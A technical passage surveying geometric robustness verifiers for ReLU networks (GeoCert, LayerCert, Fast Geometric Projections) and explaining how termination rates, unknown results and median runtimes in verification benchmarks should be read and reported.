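A search also needs a way to get from one region to the next. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) proves that the regions of a ReLU network form a polyhedral complex, so any two regions that touch share a complete face of both. The proof adds neurons one at a time and shows that each new cut preserves this property. For almost all weights, crossing a face between two regions switches exactly one ReLU, so a search can look for neighbours by flipping one neuron at a time.

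The face-to-face property also keeps the boundary of the searched area simple. In n dimensions, the outer boundary of k arbitrary overlapping polytopes can break into roughly k^(n−1) convex pieces. If the polytopes form a polyhedral complex, the boundary has at most one piece for each inequality describing them.

### GeoCert: exact distances to faces

GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, finds the largest ball around an input x in which the label stays the same. It keeps a priority queue, a list that always releases its nearest item first, and works as follows:

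1. Find the region that contains x. Compute the distance from x to each of its faces, including any piece of the decision boundary inside it, and put the faces in the queue.
2. Take the nearest face from the queue.
3. If that face lies on the decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
4. Otherwise, cross the face. If the region on the other side is new, add its faces to the queue and go back to step 2.

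The verifier computes the distance from x to each face by solving a small convex program, which minimises the distance over the points that lie on the face's plane and satisfy the region's other inequalities. This is a linear program in l-infinity and a quadratic program with linear constraints in l2. Neither has binary variables, so a solver needs only polynomial time for each face.

On the small network, GeoCert starts with two faces, at distances 0.354 and 0.707. It crosses the nearer one into the region where both neurons are on and finds the decision boundary there at 0.791. The other new face of that region, which leads to "h1 on, h2 off", is also 0.791 away. Its line passes within 0.707 of the origin, but the face begins at the corner (−0.25, 0.75). GeoCert then crosses the remaining face at 0.707 into the region where both neurons are off, which has no decision boundary. Nothing left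 in the queue is nearer than 0.791, so this is the exact radius, and the answer at ε = 0.75 is "robust".

GeoCert's result is exact because it removes faces from the queue in order of their distance from x. By the time it removes a decision boundary, it has explored everything nearer.

The search must visit every region that meets the final ball. Jordan and colleagues reduce this number with a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at a point y is m(y), any change of label is at least m(y)/L away from y. Adding this term to the distance in the queue delays faces where the margin is still large. It also gives a lower bound on the radius before the search begins. In the small network, the margin at the origin is 1.5 and changes by at most √10 per unit of l2 distance, so the radius is at least 1.5/√10, or about 0.474.

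Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues on classifiers that distinguish only the digits 1 and 7. On a network with two layers of 20 neurons, both found an average l2 radius of 1.607, but GeoCert took 21.9 seconds on average and the mixed-integer method took 5.8. GeoCert had better intermediate bounds on a larger network, where neither method could finish in five minutes. It had proved a larger radius in all five listed examples. For one image, it reached 2.251 and the mixed-integer method reached 2.0. However, the mixed-integer method tested only set radii such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so it could not have reported 2.251.

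### LayerCert: one layer at a time

GeoCert treats the regions as a general polyhedral complex and does not use information about how the network produced them. The planes of the first layer cut the input space into large regions, the second layer cuts each of those into smaller ones, and so on. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduced LayerCert, which searches this hierarchy starting with the first layer's regions.

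LayerCert's queue holds partial regions, which fix the on/off states of neurons in only the first few layers. LayerCert removes the partial region nearest to the input x and adds the smaller region inside it that contains its nearest point to x. It also adds the neighbours of the removed region across planes of the same layer. Once a region fixes the neurons of every layer, LayerCert computes the distance from x to the decision boundary inside that region.

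This saves work because a program for a first-layer region needs only the first layer's inequalities. LayerCert also computes one distance per region, while GeoCert may compute one for each face through which it can reach the region. In the small network, GeoCert measures the distance to "h1 on, h2 off" from both of its neighbours, and LayerCert measures it once. Lim and colleagues proved that, except when distances are exactly tied, every program LayerCert solves corresponds to a different GeoCert program with at least the same constraints, so LayerCert solves no more programs than GeoCert when both use the same distance measure.

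The hierarchy also lets LayerCert discard many regions at once. If interval arithmetic shows that a partial region contains no decision boundary, LayerCert can skip all the regions inside it. LayerCert can also compute a linear lower bound on the margin over the ball, of the kind alpha,beta-CROWN uses. The label can change only where that bound is zero or less, so the search can start at the nearest such point instead of at x.

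Lim and colleagues tested the variants on 12 networks that distinguish 1s from 7s, with two to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. In the l-infinity norm, a LayerCert variant with one or both of these additions was always the fastest. Every method exceeded the limit of 30 minutes per image on at least some images for the network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. They left a detailed comparison with branch-and-bound verifiers to future work, so their results show an improvement only over GeoCert.

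### Fast Geometric Projections: distances to whole planes

FGP avoids convex programs altogether. Instead of the distance to a face, it computes the distance to the unbounded plane that contains the face, which has a closed formula. If the plane is w·x' + b = 0, its distance from x is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

‖w‖* is the Euclidean length of w for l2 and the sum of the absolute values of w's entries for l-infinity. For example, the line x1 + x2 = 0.75 is 0.75/√2 ≈ 0.530 from the origin in l2 and 0.75/2 = 0.375 in l-infinity.

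The plane's coefficients come from the network's gradient with each neuron fixed on or off. A graphics processor can compute the gradients and distances for many regions at once. The first layer's planes are the same in every region, so they need to be computed only once.

Given x and ε, the basic algorithm of Fromherz and colleagues does the following:

1. Put the region that contains x in a queue.
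2. Take a region from the queue. For each rival class, compute the distance from x to the plane where the rival's score, as calculated in this region, equals the label's score.
3. If such a plane is within ε, find its nearest point p to x and run the network on p. If p has another label or lies exactly on the decision boundary, return "not robust". Otherwise, return "unknown".
4. If there is no such plane, compute the distance to the plane on which each neuron switches. Whenever that distance is within ε, flip the neuron and add the resulting region to the queue, unless it is already there or FGP has already searched it.
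5. Return to step 2. If the queue is empty, return "robust".

A theorem about FGP shows that a counterexample exists within ε if FGP returns "not robust", and that the label holds over the whole ε-ball if it returns "robust".

A "not robust" answer is correct because FGP has found a counterexample and run the network on it. For the "robust" answer, suppose FGP returned it although some point q within ε has a different label. The straight line from x to q stays inside the ball and passes through a finite sequence of regions, entering each only once because they are convex. Between one region and the next, the line crosses the plane of the neuron that switches. The crossing point is within ε, so the plane is too, and FGP must have added the next region to its queue. By induction, FGP visited every region along the line.

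The label changes somewhere on the line, so a piece of the decision boundary lies inside a region that FGP visited. The plane containing that piece is also within ε. FGP returns "not robust" or "unknown" whenever it finds such a plane, so it cannot have returned "robust".

The proof works with this shortcut because a plane is never farther away than a face that lies on it. FGP may therefore search unnecessary regions, but it never skips one it needs to search.

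### Where "unknown" comes from

The table shows what FGP does on the small network at four l2 radii, if it checks h1's line before h2's.

| Radius | Regions searched (h1, h2) | What ends the search | FGP's answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | off, on; on, on | The queue is empty | Robust | Robust |
| 0.75 | All four | A line at 0.530 whose nearest point has label A | Unknown | Robust |
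| 0.80 | off, on; on, on | A tie between A and B at (0.25, 0.75) | Not robust | Not robust |
| 1.10 | off, on | A line at 1.061 whose nearest point has label A | Unknown | Not robust |

Only h1's line is within a radius of 0.70, since h2's is 0.707 away. FGP searches two regions and finds no decision line closer than 0.791, so it proves robustness.

At radius 0.75, the ball also reaches h2's line, so FGP also enters the region with h1 on and h2 off. That region lies outside the ball, since its nearest point is 0.791 from the origin, but FGP enters it because it measures the distance to the lines that bound the region rather than to the region itself. The region's linear formulas give A and B equal scores on the line x1 + x2 = 0.75, which is 0.530 from the origin. The nearest point on that line is (0.375, 0.375), where h2 is actually on, A = 1.5 and B = 0.5. The label there is still A, so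 FGP returns "unknown". GeoCert returns "robust" at this radius because it measures the distance to the actual face.

At radius 1.10, FGP stops in its first region without an answer. The line x2 − x1 = 1.5 is 1.061 from the input, but its nearest point, (−0.75, 0.75), lies in another region and has label A. This time the network is not robust, since two labels tie at a point 0.791 from the input.

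Fromherz and colleagues also implemented a variant that records the inconclusive boundary and keeps searching. At 1.10, it finds the tie at (0.25, 0.75) and returns "not robust". At 0.75, it still returns "unknown", because there is no counterexample and it cannot return "robust" after recording an inconclusive boundary. In a test on four MNIST networks, this variant reduced the number of unknown results from 40 to 15.

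On real images, FGP can also return unknown because the nearest point has a pixel value below 0 or above 1, which makes it an invalid counterexample. The result can also be unknown in l-infinity, where a plane can have many nearest points because any pixel with a weight of zero can change freely within the allowed distance. FGP tests only one of these points, which may keep its label even if another would not.

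Although FGP is incomplete, Fromherz and colleagues group it with exact methods and compare it mainly with GeoCert and mixed-integer programming. This is arguably reasonable because FGP can prove either robustness or its absence, and does so in most runs, whereas many incomplete verifiers can only answer "robust" or "unknown". But FGP can also answer "unknown", which a complete verifier does not. Fromherz and colleagues point out that FGP could call a constraint solver whenever a boundary is inconclusive, which would make it complete but slower.

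FGP can also compute a lower bound on the radius, using a priority queue of plane distances. On the small network, this variant stops when it reaches the same inconclusive line and gives a bound of 0.707, about 89% of the exact radius of 0.791.

### What the cost depends on

The running time of all three methods depends mainly on how many regions lie near the input. If k neurons can switch inside the ball, the ball may contain up to 2^k regions, so the running time can grow exponentially with k, as it can for branch and bound.

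The number of regions in the whole input space grows quickly with width and depth. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted every region of small networks with five inputs. With 16 neurons per layer, one hidden layer produced about 6,900 regions and four produced about 5 million. Four layers of 4 neurons each produced about 1,200.

The number of neighbours per region grows much less. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average when the network has d inputs, whatever its width and depth. For MNIST this limit is 1,568, which is too high to be useful for a small classifier because a region can't have more neighbours than the network has neurons. They also proved that every region has at least as many neighbours as the network has first-layer neurons or inputs, whichever is fewer. In mnist20x3,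 each region therefore has between 20 and 60 neighbours. Adding layers makes a search longer mostly by adding regions rather than by giving each region many more neighbours.

Real images may be harder starting points than random ones. In all three trained networks that Gaines and Bi examined, regions containing training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, the upper limit on the average number per region. The evidence for MNIST is indirect because they analysed only the network's last three layers, using a five-dimensional hidden representation as input instead of the pixels.

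There is probably no fast way to predict the size of a search from a network's weights. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) showed that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient method would also solve counting problems believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. These results concern the worst case over the whole input space, but the problems are unlikely to be much easier in general when restricted to a ball around an input.

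Stargalla and colleagues also found six different definitions of "linear region" in the literature. One of their example networks has seven activation regions but computes a function with only three linear pieces. A search over on/off states can therefore cross boundaries where the linear formula for the output stays the same. FGP may do even more unnecessary work, because it never checks whether any input produces the combination of states it adds to its queue.

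### Training that moves the boundaries away

If no neuron switches within ε of the input, the search ends after one region. This happens in the small network at ε = 0.3, because the nearest line where a neuron switches is 0.354 away.

Ordinary adversarial training is meant to keep decision boundaries away from the data, but it doesn't directly do the same for the boundaries between linear regions. As Fromherz and colleagues explain, a network can be highly robust and still be slow to verify, because dozens of neurons switch on or off close to the input without changing the label.

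Maximum margin regularization, which Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein introduced in 2019, adds a penalty to the training loss when a training image is too close to a region boundary or a decision boundary. Fromherz and colleagues set the desired distance from both kinds of boundary to 2.5, ten times the l2 radius they later verified on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each update moved up to 100 region boundaries and 9 decision boundaries, one for each rival class.

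ReLU stability training uses the bounds on each neuron's input instead of its distance from the data. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron over the epsilon ball, then add the penalty

−tanh(1 + u·l).

For an unstable neuron, l is negative and u is positive, so their product is negative and the penalty rises towards 1 as the bounds move farther from zero. If both have the same sign, the neuron is stable and the penalty falls towards −1. At an l-infinity radius of 0.6, h1 in the small network has bounds of −1.7 and 0.7 and a penalty of about 0.19. At radius 0.2, its bounds are −0.9 and −0.1 and the penalty is about −0.80.

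The method is meant for mixed-integer verification, but it also helps geometric searches, because a stable neuron's plane doesn't cut the ball into more regions.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on MNIST at an l-infinity radius of 0.1:

| Training | Images proved robust | Average time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.00% | 2,970 |
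| With a penalty on large weights | 82.17% | 21.99 |
| With small weights also set to zero | 89.13% | 11.71 |
| With some ReLUs also removed | 91.58% | 6.43 |
| With ReLU stability training | 94.33% | 0.49 |

The top row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of an hour each, while the other rows used a limit of 120 seconds. Most of the improvement came before stability training, from making the weights sparse, which simplifies the solver's constraints. Stability training then made verification about 13 times faster. Accuracy on unchanged images fell only from 99.17% to 98.94% by the fourth row.

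ReLU stability training can reduce accuracy much more on harder tasks. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained this way, FGP proved robustness for 86 of 100 images, but the network classified only 27 of those correctly. Moving region boundaries away from the data makes the network simpler around each image, and it may become too simple to classify well.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) theoretically links simplicity to robustness by relating the density of linear regions near the data to the network's total variation, a measure of how much its output changes overall. Networks with fewer regions near the data may therefore be more robust as well as faster to verify.

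### Exact region enumeration in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on listing regions has mostly come from control and explanation rather than image classification. The fastest tool is *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), designed to prove that control systems are stable. It uses the same hierarchy of layers as LayerCert, but relies on the fact that once a first-layer region is known, the smaller regions inside it don't depend on any other first-layer region. Many processor cores can therefore search at the same time without sharing a queue or a list of visited regions.

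On a 64-core machine, Hyperlyve listed all 6.37 million regions of a network with eight inputs and 512 hidden neurons in 940 seconds. Two other tools had not finished after an hour. On one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 neurons, Hyperlyve took 8 seconds and the other tools took 350 and 1,212. A robustness search at a fixed radius could also split its work across cores, because it doesn't have to visit the regions in order of distance.

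Other methods avoid listing every region. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) explains why a network did not choose a particular class by searching outward from the input's region until it reaches a region where the network does choose that class. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) looks only for regions that a network's zero boundary crosses. It picks two points where the output has opposite signs, then repeatedly halves the segment between them until it is short enough to identify a region on the boundary. A classifier's decision boundary could be traced in a similar way, but it may consist of several separate pieces, and following one would not prove that the others stay outside the epsilon ball.

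These methods do not make it possible to list all the regions of an MNIST classifier in pixel space. Hyperlyve's enumeration tests use at most eight inputs, while an MNIST image has 784. Hyperlyve finds a region's faces with a geometric algorithm whose worst-case computation grows roughly as m^(p/2) for m planes and p inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice as p grows, but using them would bring back the per-face computation that FGP was designed to avoid.

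## What do termination rates and unknown results measure?

FGP avoids solving a convex program for each face, but it sometimes stops without a verdict. Fromherz and colleagues (2020) compared FGP with GeoCert and MIPVerify to test whether this tradeoff was worthwhile. Stronger verifiers have appeared since, so the ranking is out of date. The comparison still helps show what a termination rate measures, because the paper counts each kind of outcome separately.

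### An l2 comparison from 2020

For each network, Fromherz and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and checked whether the label stayed the same within an l2 radius of 0.25. Each verifier had 120 seconds per image. They ran every test on one desktop computer with a graphics card, which FGP can use. The FGP results come from the variant that keeps searching after reaching an inconclusive boundary.

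Each cell below gives the number of images with each outcome, in the order robust / not robust / unknown / timeout. GeoCert and MIPVerify are exact, so they have no unknown results.

| Network | Trained for easy verification? | FGP | GeoCert | MIPVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist20x3 | No | 87 / 8 / 4 / 1 | 82 / 9 / 0 / 9 | 58 / 9 / 0 / 33 |
| mnist20x6 | No | 79 / 9 / 5 / 7 | 49 / 9 / 0 / 42 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 |
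| mnist20x9 | No | 44 / 16 / 3 / 37 | 10 / 10 / 0 / 80 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 |
| mnist40x3 | No | 54 / 6 / 3 / 37 | 16 / 11 / 0 / 73 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 |
| fmnist200x4* | Yes | 81 / 14 / 4 / 1 | 45 / 14 / 0 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 |
| fmnist200x6* | Yes | 66 / 12 / 3 / 19 | 28 / 5 / 0 / 67 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 |
| fmnist100x20* | Yes | 86 / 7 / 7 / 0 | 42 / 8 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 |

The four MNIST networks had ordinary adversarial training, while the three Fashion-MNIST networks had maximum margin regularization, so the table cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the dataset.

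MIPVerify's zeros depend heavily on the time limit. Fromherz and colleagues note that its developers had reported solve times of 100 to 1,000 seconds on an MNIST network with three layers of 20 neurons. The 120-second limit is near the bottom of that range, so MIPVerify might have decided nearly every image on mnist20x3 if given 1,000 seconds. For the other six networks, the table shows only that 120 seconds was not enough.

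### Stopping is not the same as deciding

The termination rate is the share of instances on which a verifier stops within its time limit, with or without a verdict. The decided rate counts only instances that end in a "robust" or "not robust" verdict. The two rates are equal for an exact verifier that runs without errors, but they differ for FGP, which can stop without a verdict.

Termination rate counts runs that end in "unknown", so a verifier could reach 100% without deciding a single image. On mnist20x3, FGP terminated on 99 images and decided 95, while GeoCert decided 91 and MIPVerify 67. FGP leads GeoCert by eight percentage points in termination rate but by four in decided rate. On fmnist100x20*, FGP terminated on every image but left seven undecided.

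The difference can be larger for one kind of verdict than for all verdicts combined. In a separate l-infinity test on mnist20x3, FGP terminated on all 100 images, proved 94 robust and returned unknown for the other six. It found no counterexamples, while GeoCert found five, so those five images must be among FGP's six unknown results.

When a verifier leaves images undecided, its results also give only a range for the share of images that are robust. On mnist20x3, FGP proved 87 of the 100 images robust and left five undecided, so between 87 and 92 are robust. GeoCert's results alone give a range of 82 to 91, and MIPVerify's give 58 to 91. All three verifiers ran on the same images, so their results can be combined. If every verdict is correct, FGP's results show that at least 87 images are robust, and GeoCert's and MIPVerify's each show that at least nine are not, which narrows the range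 to 87 to 91.

In a sample of 100 images, a proved share of 87% is compatible with a share of roughly 79% to 92% over the whole test set. This sampling uncertainty matters less when comparing verifiers, since they all received the same images.

### Verified robust accuracy is a lower bound

Verified robust accuracy is lower than the share of images proved robust because it doesn't count misclassified images. On mnist20x3, FGP proved 87 images robust, but the network misclassified five of them, so the verified robust accuracy was 0.82.

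Verified robust accuracy counts undecided images as failures, so it is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy. To get an upper bound, Fromherz and colleagues ran a 1,000-step projected gradient descent attack on each correctly classified image that every verifier had left undecided, then added the images that survived to the best verified robust accuracy.

| Network | FGP | GeoCert | MIPVerify | Upper bound |
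|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist20x3 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| mnist20x6 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| mnist20x9 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| mnist40x3 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| fmnist200x4* | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| fmnist200x6* | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| fmnist100x20* | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

On mnist20x3, the bounds of 0.82 and 0.84 leave only two images in doubt. On mnist20x9, the true value could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.82. GeoCert's figure of 0.10 is low mostly because GeoCert takes a long time on this network, so on its own the figure could make the network look more fragile than it is.

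The counts in the first table give a tighter upper bound for mnist40x3. GeoCert found 11 images that are not robust, and the network misclassified three of the 54 that FGP proved robust. That rules out 14 images, so the true robust accuracy on this sample is at most 0.86, not 0.89.

Xiao and colleagues define "provable adversarial accuracy" as the share of test inputs that a verifier can prove robust within a given time limit. They point out that a highly robust network can score badly on this measure if verification is too slow.

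Unknown results can affect which of two networks looks more robust. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, alpha,beta-CROWN ran on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. At an l-infinity radius of 2/255, it certified 66.04% of the images for one convolutional network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version of the network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The true values are therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust.

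### Why a run ends without a verdict

Some undecided results come from the method itself and would not change with more time. This happens when FGP reaches an inconclusive decision plane or when SuperSimple's bounds are too loose.

A verifier times out when its search takes longer than the limit, and the reason varies. Troxell and colleagues measured several properties of each instance to see which ones were associated with timeouts. One was the gap between the smallest margin they found by sampling and the lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the size of that margin. This ratio was at least 200,000 on 16 of the 90 instances in a benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, far higher than on the rest. Extremely loose bounds were probably the main obstacle on those 16 instances. The share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when the margin depended on only a few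 input directions.

A verifier can also run out of memory, and the amount available depends on the machine. The computers offered to competition entrants in 2026 had between 61 and 256 GB of main memory, so a run that fails on one could finish on another. That year, the developers of nnenum, another entry, changed how it handles convolutional layers to reduce its memory use.

Some verifiers do not support certain networks at all. Fromherz and colleagues also tested a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, and their table lists GeoCert as "not supported" and MIPVerify as timing out 100 times. Neither tool decided any image, but a longer time limit could have helped only MIPVerify. Troxell and colleagues also distinguish unsupported networks from unsuccessful runs. PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum all scored zero on their 22 polynomial networks, but PyRAT ran without success, while the other two did not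 support the networks.

The labels in a results file don't always show why a verifier failed to decide an instance. SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective input dimensions, regardless of how hard the property is to prove. Ladner and colleagues leave a verifier out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, so a missing row may also mean a decided rate of zero.

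### Counterexamples are often easier than proofs

Troxell and colleagues note that attacks such as projected gradient descent often find counterexamples quickly. A proof of robustness, however, has to cover the whole perturbation ball. The difficult cases tend to be robust instances with a small margin or loose bounds.

This difference can be large. In the competition's regular track, SuperSimple, which runs only an attack and some quick bounds, found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the 1,182 found by the overall winner, alpha,beta-CROWN. But SuperSimple proved only 544 instances robust, 27% of alpha,beta-CROWN's 1,982.

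A verifier's decided rate therefore depends on the mix of instances. The table shows two of the competition's benchmarks. "CORA" consists of fully connected networks trained on MNIST and two colour-image datasets, and "CIFAR-100" of larger image networks.

| Benchmark and verifier | Robust | Not robust | Decided rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA (180 instances): alpha,beta-CROWN | 25 | 127 | 84.4% |
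| CORA: SuperSimple | 21 | 126 | 81.7% |
| CORA: nnenum | 21 | 1 | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (200 instances): alpha,beta-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100: SuperSimple | 0 | 33 | 16.5% |

SuperSimple nearly matches the winner on CORA, where most of the decided instances have counterexamples. It falls far behind on CIFAR-100, where most of them are robust, even though it finds as many counterexamples as alpha,beta-CROWN. SuperSimple and nnenum proved the same number of CORA instances robust, but SuperSimple's decided rate is almost 70 points higher because nnenum found only one counterexample.

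"Not robust" instances are easy mainly because verifiers run an attack first. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested whether SYMPHONY, a mixed-integer solver, could solve an instance faster by reusing information from a similar one it had already solved. Without that information, SYMPHONY timed out on most instances that were expected to have counterexamples, probably because it lacked a specialised attack. When only the radius changed, 2,021 of the mixed-integer runs could start from a "robust" result and only 141 from a "not robust" one.

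The choice of instances can change the rate just as much. When alpha,beta-CROWN ran on every test image for six certified networks, including the two CIFAR-10 networks above, it timed out on 5% of 60,000 instances. The competition benchmark built from these networks contains 60 instances, of which 18 had timed out in that run and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. alpha,beta-CROWN decided 63% of these 60. The competition's shorter time limit probably contributed to the drop, but most of it likely comes from the deliberate choice of hard instances.

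### What happens when undecided inputs are dropped

A paper that reports the share of robust inputs has to do something with the undecided ones. It can count them as not robust, as verified robust accuracy does, count them as robust, or drop them. On mnist40x3, the choice gives very different results for the same 100 images:

| Treatment of undecided images | Robust share from FGP | Robust share from GeoCert |
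|---|---|---|
| Count them as not robust | 54% | 16% |
| Drop them | 90% | 59% |
| Count them as robust | 94% | 89% |

FGP proved 54 of the 100 images robust and GeoCert found counterexamples for 11, so the true share of robust images is between 54% and 89%. Excluding the images FGP left undecided gives 90%, which is above this range. Doing the same for GeoCert gives 59%, which is possible but probably too low, because the attack found no counterexamples for most of the undecided images.

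The two errors go in opposite directions because the verifiers leave different kinds of images undecided. GeoCert can stop as soon as it reaches a decision boundary, but it has to search every region that meets the ball to prove robustness, so its timeouts tend to occur on robust images. FGP returns "unknown" only when a decision plane lies within the radius, which is more likely when the image is not robust. Dropping undecided images would be harmless only if they were robust about as often as the decided ones.

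Fromherz and colleagues may themselves have left out some timeouts when comparing FGP with GeoCert. They write that FGP matched GeoCert's result on every image that GeoCert decided, except for three non-robust images on mnist40x3. But GeoCert found five more counterexamples than FGP on that network and one more on mnist20x3. Their statement fits these counts only if it excludes images on which FGP timed out.

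In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They used alpha,beta-CROWN to check whether a circuit's output stayed close to the full network's throughout an l-infinity ball. They limited most queries to 45 seconds and left timeouts out of the robustness statistics "for fairness".

Excluding cases made little difference in their first experiment, where they left out 1% of the MNIST cases. With those cases included, the reported robustness of 19.2% for circuits found by sampling would have been between 19% and 20%.

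The second experiment tested circuits while the rest of the network took on any values that inputs from the ball could produce. Hadad and colleagues excluded 12% of the MNIST cases and 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases. They compared two standard ways of finding circuits, one that sets everything outside the circuit to zero and one that sets it to its average value. On CIFAR-10, they reported robustness of 46.4% for the first and 33.3% for the second, which correspond to 32 and 23 of the 69 cases left from the original 100. If the excluded cases were counted, robustness could be anywhere from 32% to 63% for the first method and from 23% to 54% for the second.

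The ranges overlap, so the results don't show which of the two standard methods is more robust on CIFAR-10. The overlap doesn't affect the study's main finding, which is that its own method's circuits were 100% robust, well above the top of either range. That method accepts a change to a circuit only after the verifier has certified it.

### What a fair table would report

A fair table would count six outcomes separately: robust, not robust, unknown, timeout, out of memory or crashed, and unsupported. These counts would add up to the same total for every verifier. The table would also state the time limit, the hardware and how the instances were chosen. The competition's tables already separate proofs from counterexamples, but they combine all the undecided outcomes.

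Proofs and counterexamples are worth comparing separately, because a verifier can decide more images overall and still find fewer counterexamples. On mnist40x3, FGP decided 60 images and GeoCert 27. FGP proved 54 images robust and GeoCert 16, but GeoCert found 11 counterexamples and FGP only 6. Running the same attack before every verifier, and reporting its results on a separate line, would show how much each verifier adds to the attack.

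The table should give the network's robust share as a range instead of a single percentage. It should list verified robust accuracy beside an upper bound from attacks, as in the 2020 comparison. A paper that drops undecided inputs should report how many it dropped and give the range with them included.

No range is needed when the answers are known. The 225 instances in the main test by Troxell and colleagues are robust by construction, so every undecided one is a missed proof. Of the 14 instances built from pairs of neurons that can never both be off, PyRAT proved all, alpha,beta-CROWN proved 13 and Marabou proved two. Such a test set directly measures how well a verifier proves robustness, but it would also need non-robust instances to measure how well a verifier finds counterexamples.

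## What does a median runtime show, and what does it hide?

Papers usually report how long a verifier took as well as what it decided. In their l2 comparison, Fromherz and colleagues gave each verifier's median runtime, the middle value when its runs are sorted by time. With 100 images, this is halfway between the 50th and 51st fastest times.

The median suits verification because runtimes spread over several orders of magnitude. On mnist20x3, FGP's median was 0.012 seconds, but one run hit the limit of 120 seconds, 10,000 times as long. That run alone adds 1.2 seconds to the mean over 100 images, 100 times the median. The median would be the same if that run had needed two days, so it gives a better idea than the mean of how long a typical image takes, but it doesn't show how long the slowest images take.

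### Where the time limit cuts off the median

If more than half of a verifier's runs time out, we know only that its median runtime is over 120 seconds, so any speed ratio based on it is a lower bound. The table gives the medians in seconds and their approximate ratios.

| Network | FGP | GeoCert | MIPVerify | GeoCert ÷ FGP | MIPVerify ÷ FGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist20x3 | 0.012 | 10.99 | 97.02 | 900 | 8,000 |
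| mnist20x6 | 0.174 | 78.93 | over 120 | 450 | over 680 |
| mnist20x9 | 7.389 | over 120 | over 120 | over 16 | over 16 |
| mnist40x3 | 6.712 | over 120 | over 120 | over 17 | over 17 |
| fmnist200x4* | 0.025 | 54.85 | over 120 | 2,200 | over 4,700 |
| fmnist200x6* | 0.087 | over 120 | over 120 | over 1,300 | over 1,300 |
| fmnist100x20* | 0.057 | over 120 | over 120 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 |

Fromherz and colleagues write that FGP is always two to three orders of magnitude faster than GeoCert. The medians support a lead of at least that size on five of the seven networks. On the other two, mnist20x9 and mnist40x3, the medians show only that FGP was at least 16 or 17 times faster, so the true ratio could be 20 or 20,000.

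The paper also infers from MIPVerify's frequent timeouts that FGP is at least 10,000 times faster. No row shows a speedup that large. The closest is mnist20x3, the only network on which MIPVerify's median is below the time limit. The claim may well be true of the other networks, but because runs stop at 120 seconds, the medians could show it only if FGP's median were 0.012 seconds or less.

A single image can determine whether a median runtime is reported as an exact number or only as a lower bound. On fmnist100x20*, GeoCert timed out on exactly 50 of the 100 images, so its 50th fastest run finished but its 51st did not, and its median is reported as "over 120". If one more run had finished, the median would have been a number below 120.

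Even when both medians are known, their ratio need not be the typical ratio on one image, because the two medians can come from different images. The same paper shows how large such a gap can be, though for mean certified radii rather than median runtimes. On a Fashion-MNIST network with three layers of 1,000 neurons, FGP proved a mean radius of 0.083, and FastLin, a fast incomplete method, proved 0.021, about a quarter as much. But when Fromherz and colleagues computed the ratio for each image, the median was 0.035, so on a typical image FastLin proved less than a twentieth of FGP's radius.

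### Quick "unknown" answers lower the median

A median runtime over all runs includes those that end in "unknown", so giving up early can lower a verifier's median. Fromherz and colleagues timed FGP both in its basic form, which stops at the first inconclusive boundary, and with the full search.

| Network | Unknown, basic | Unknown, full search | Median, basic (s) | Median, full search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
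| mnist20x3 | 7 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| mnist20x6 | 8 | 5 | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| mnist20x9 | 16 | 3 | 4.897 | 7.389 |
| mnist40x3 | 9 | 3 | 5.417 | 6.712 |

On mnist20x9, the basic variant has a median runtime a third lower than the full search, but leaves 13 more images unknown. The main comparison uses the full search, so its medians are higher than they could have been.

A verifier that immediately returned "unknown" on 51 of 100 images would have a median runtime near zero, even if it timed out on the other 49. Some real tools behave similarly. SuperSimple left more than 80% of the competition's CIFAR-100 instances undecided, so its median there would probably be the time it takes to stop without an answer.

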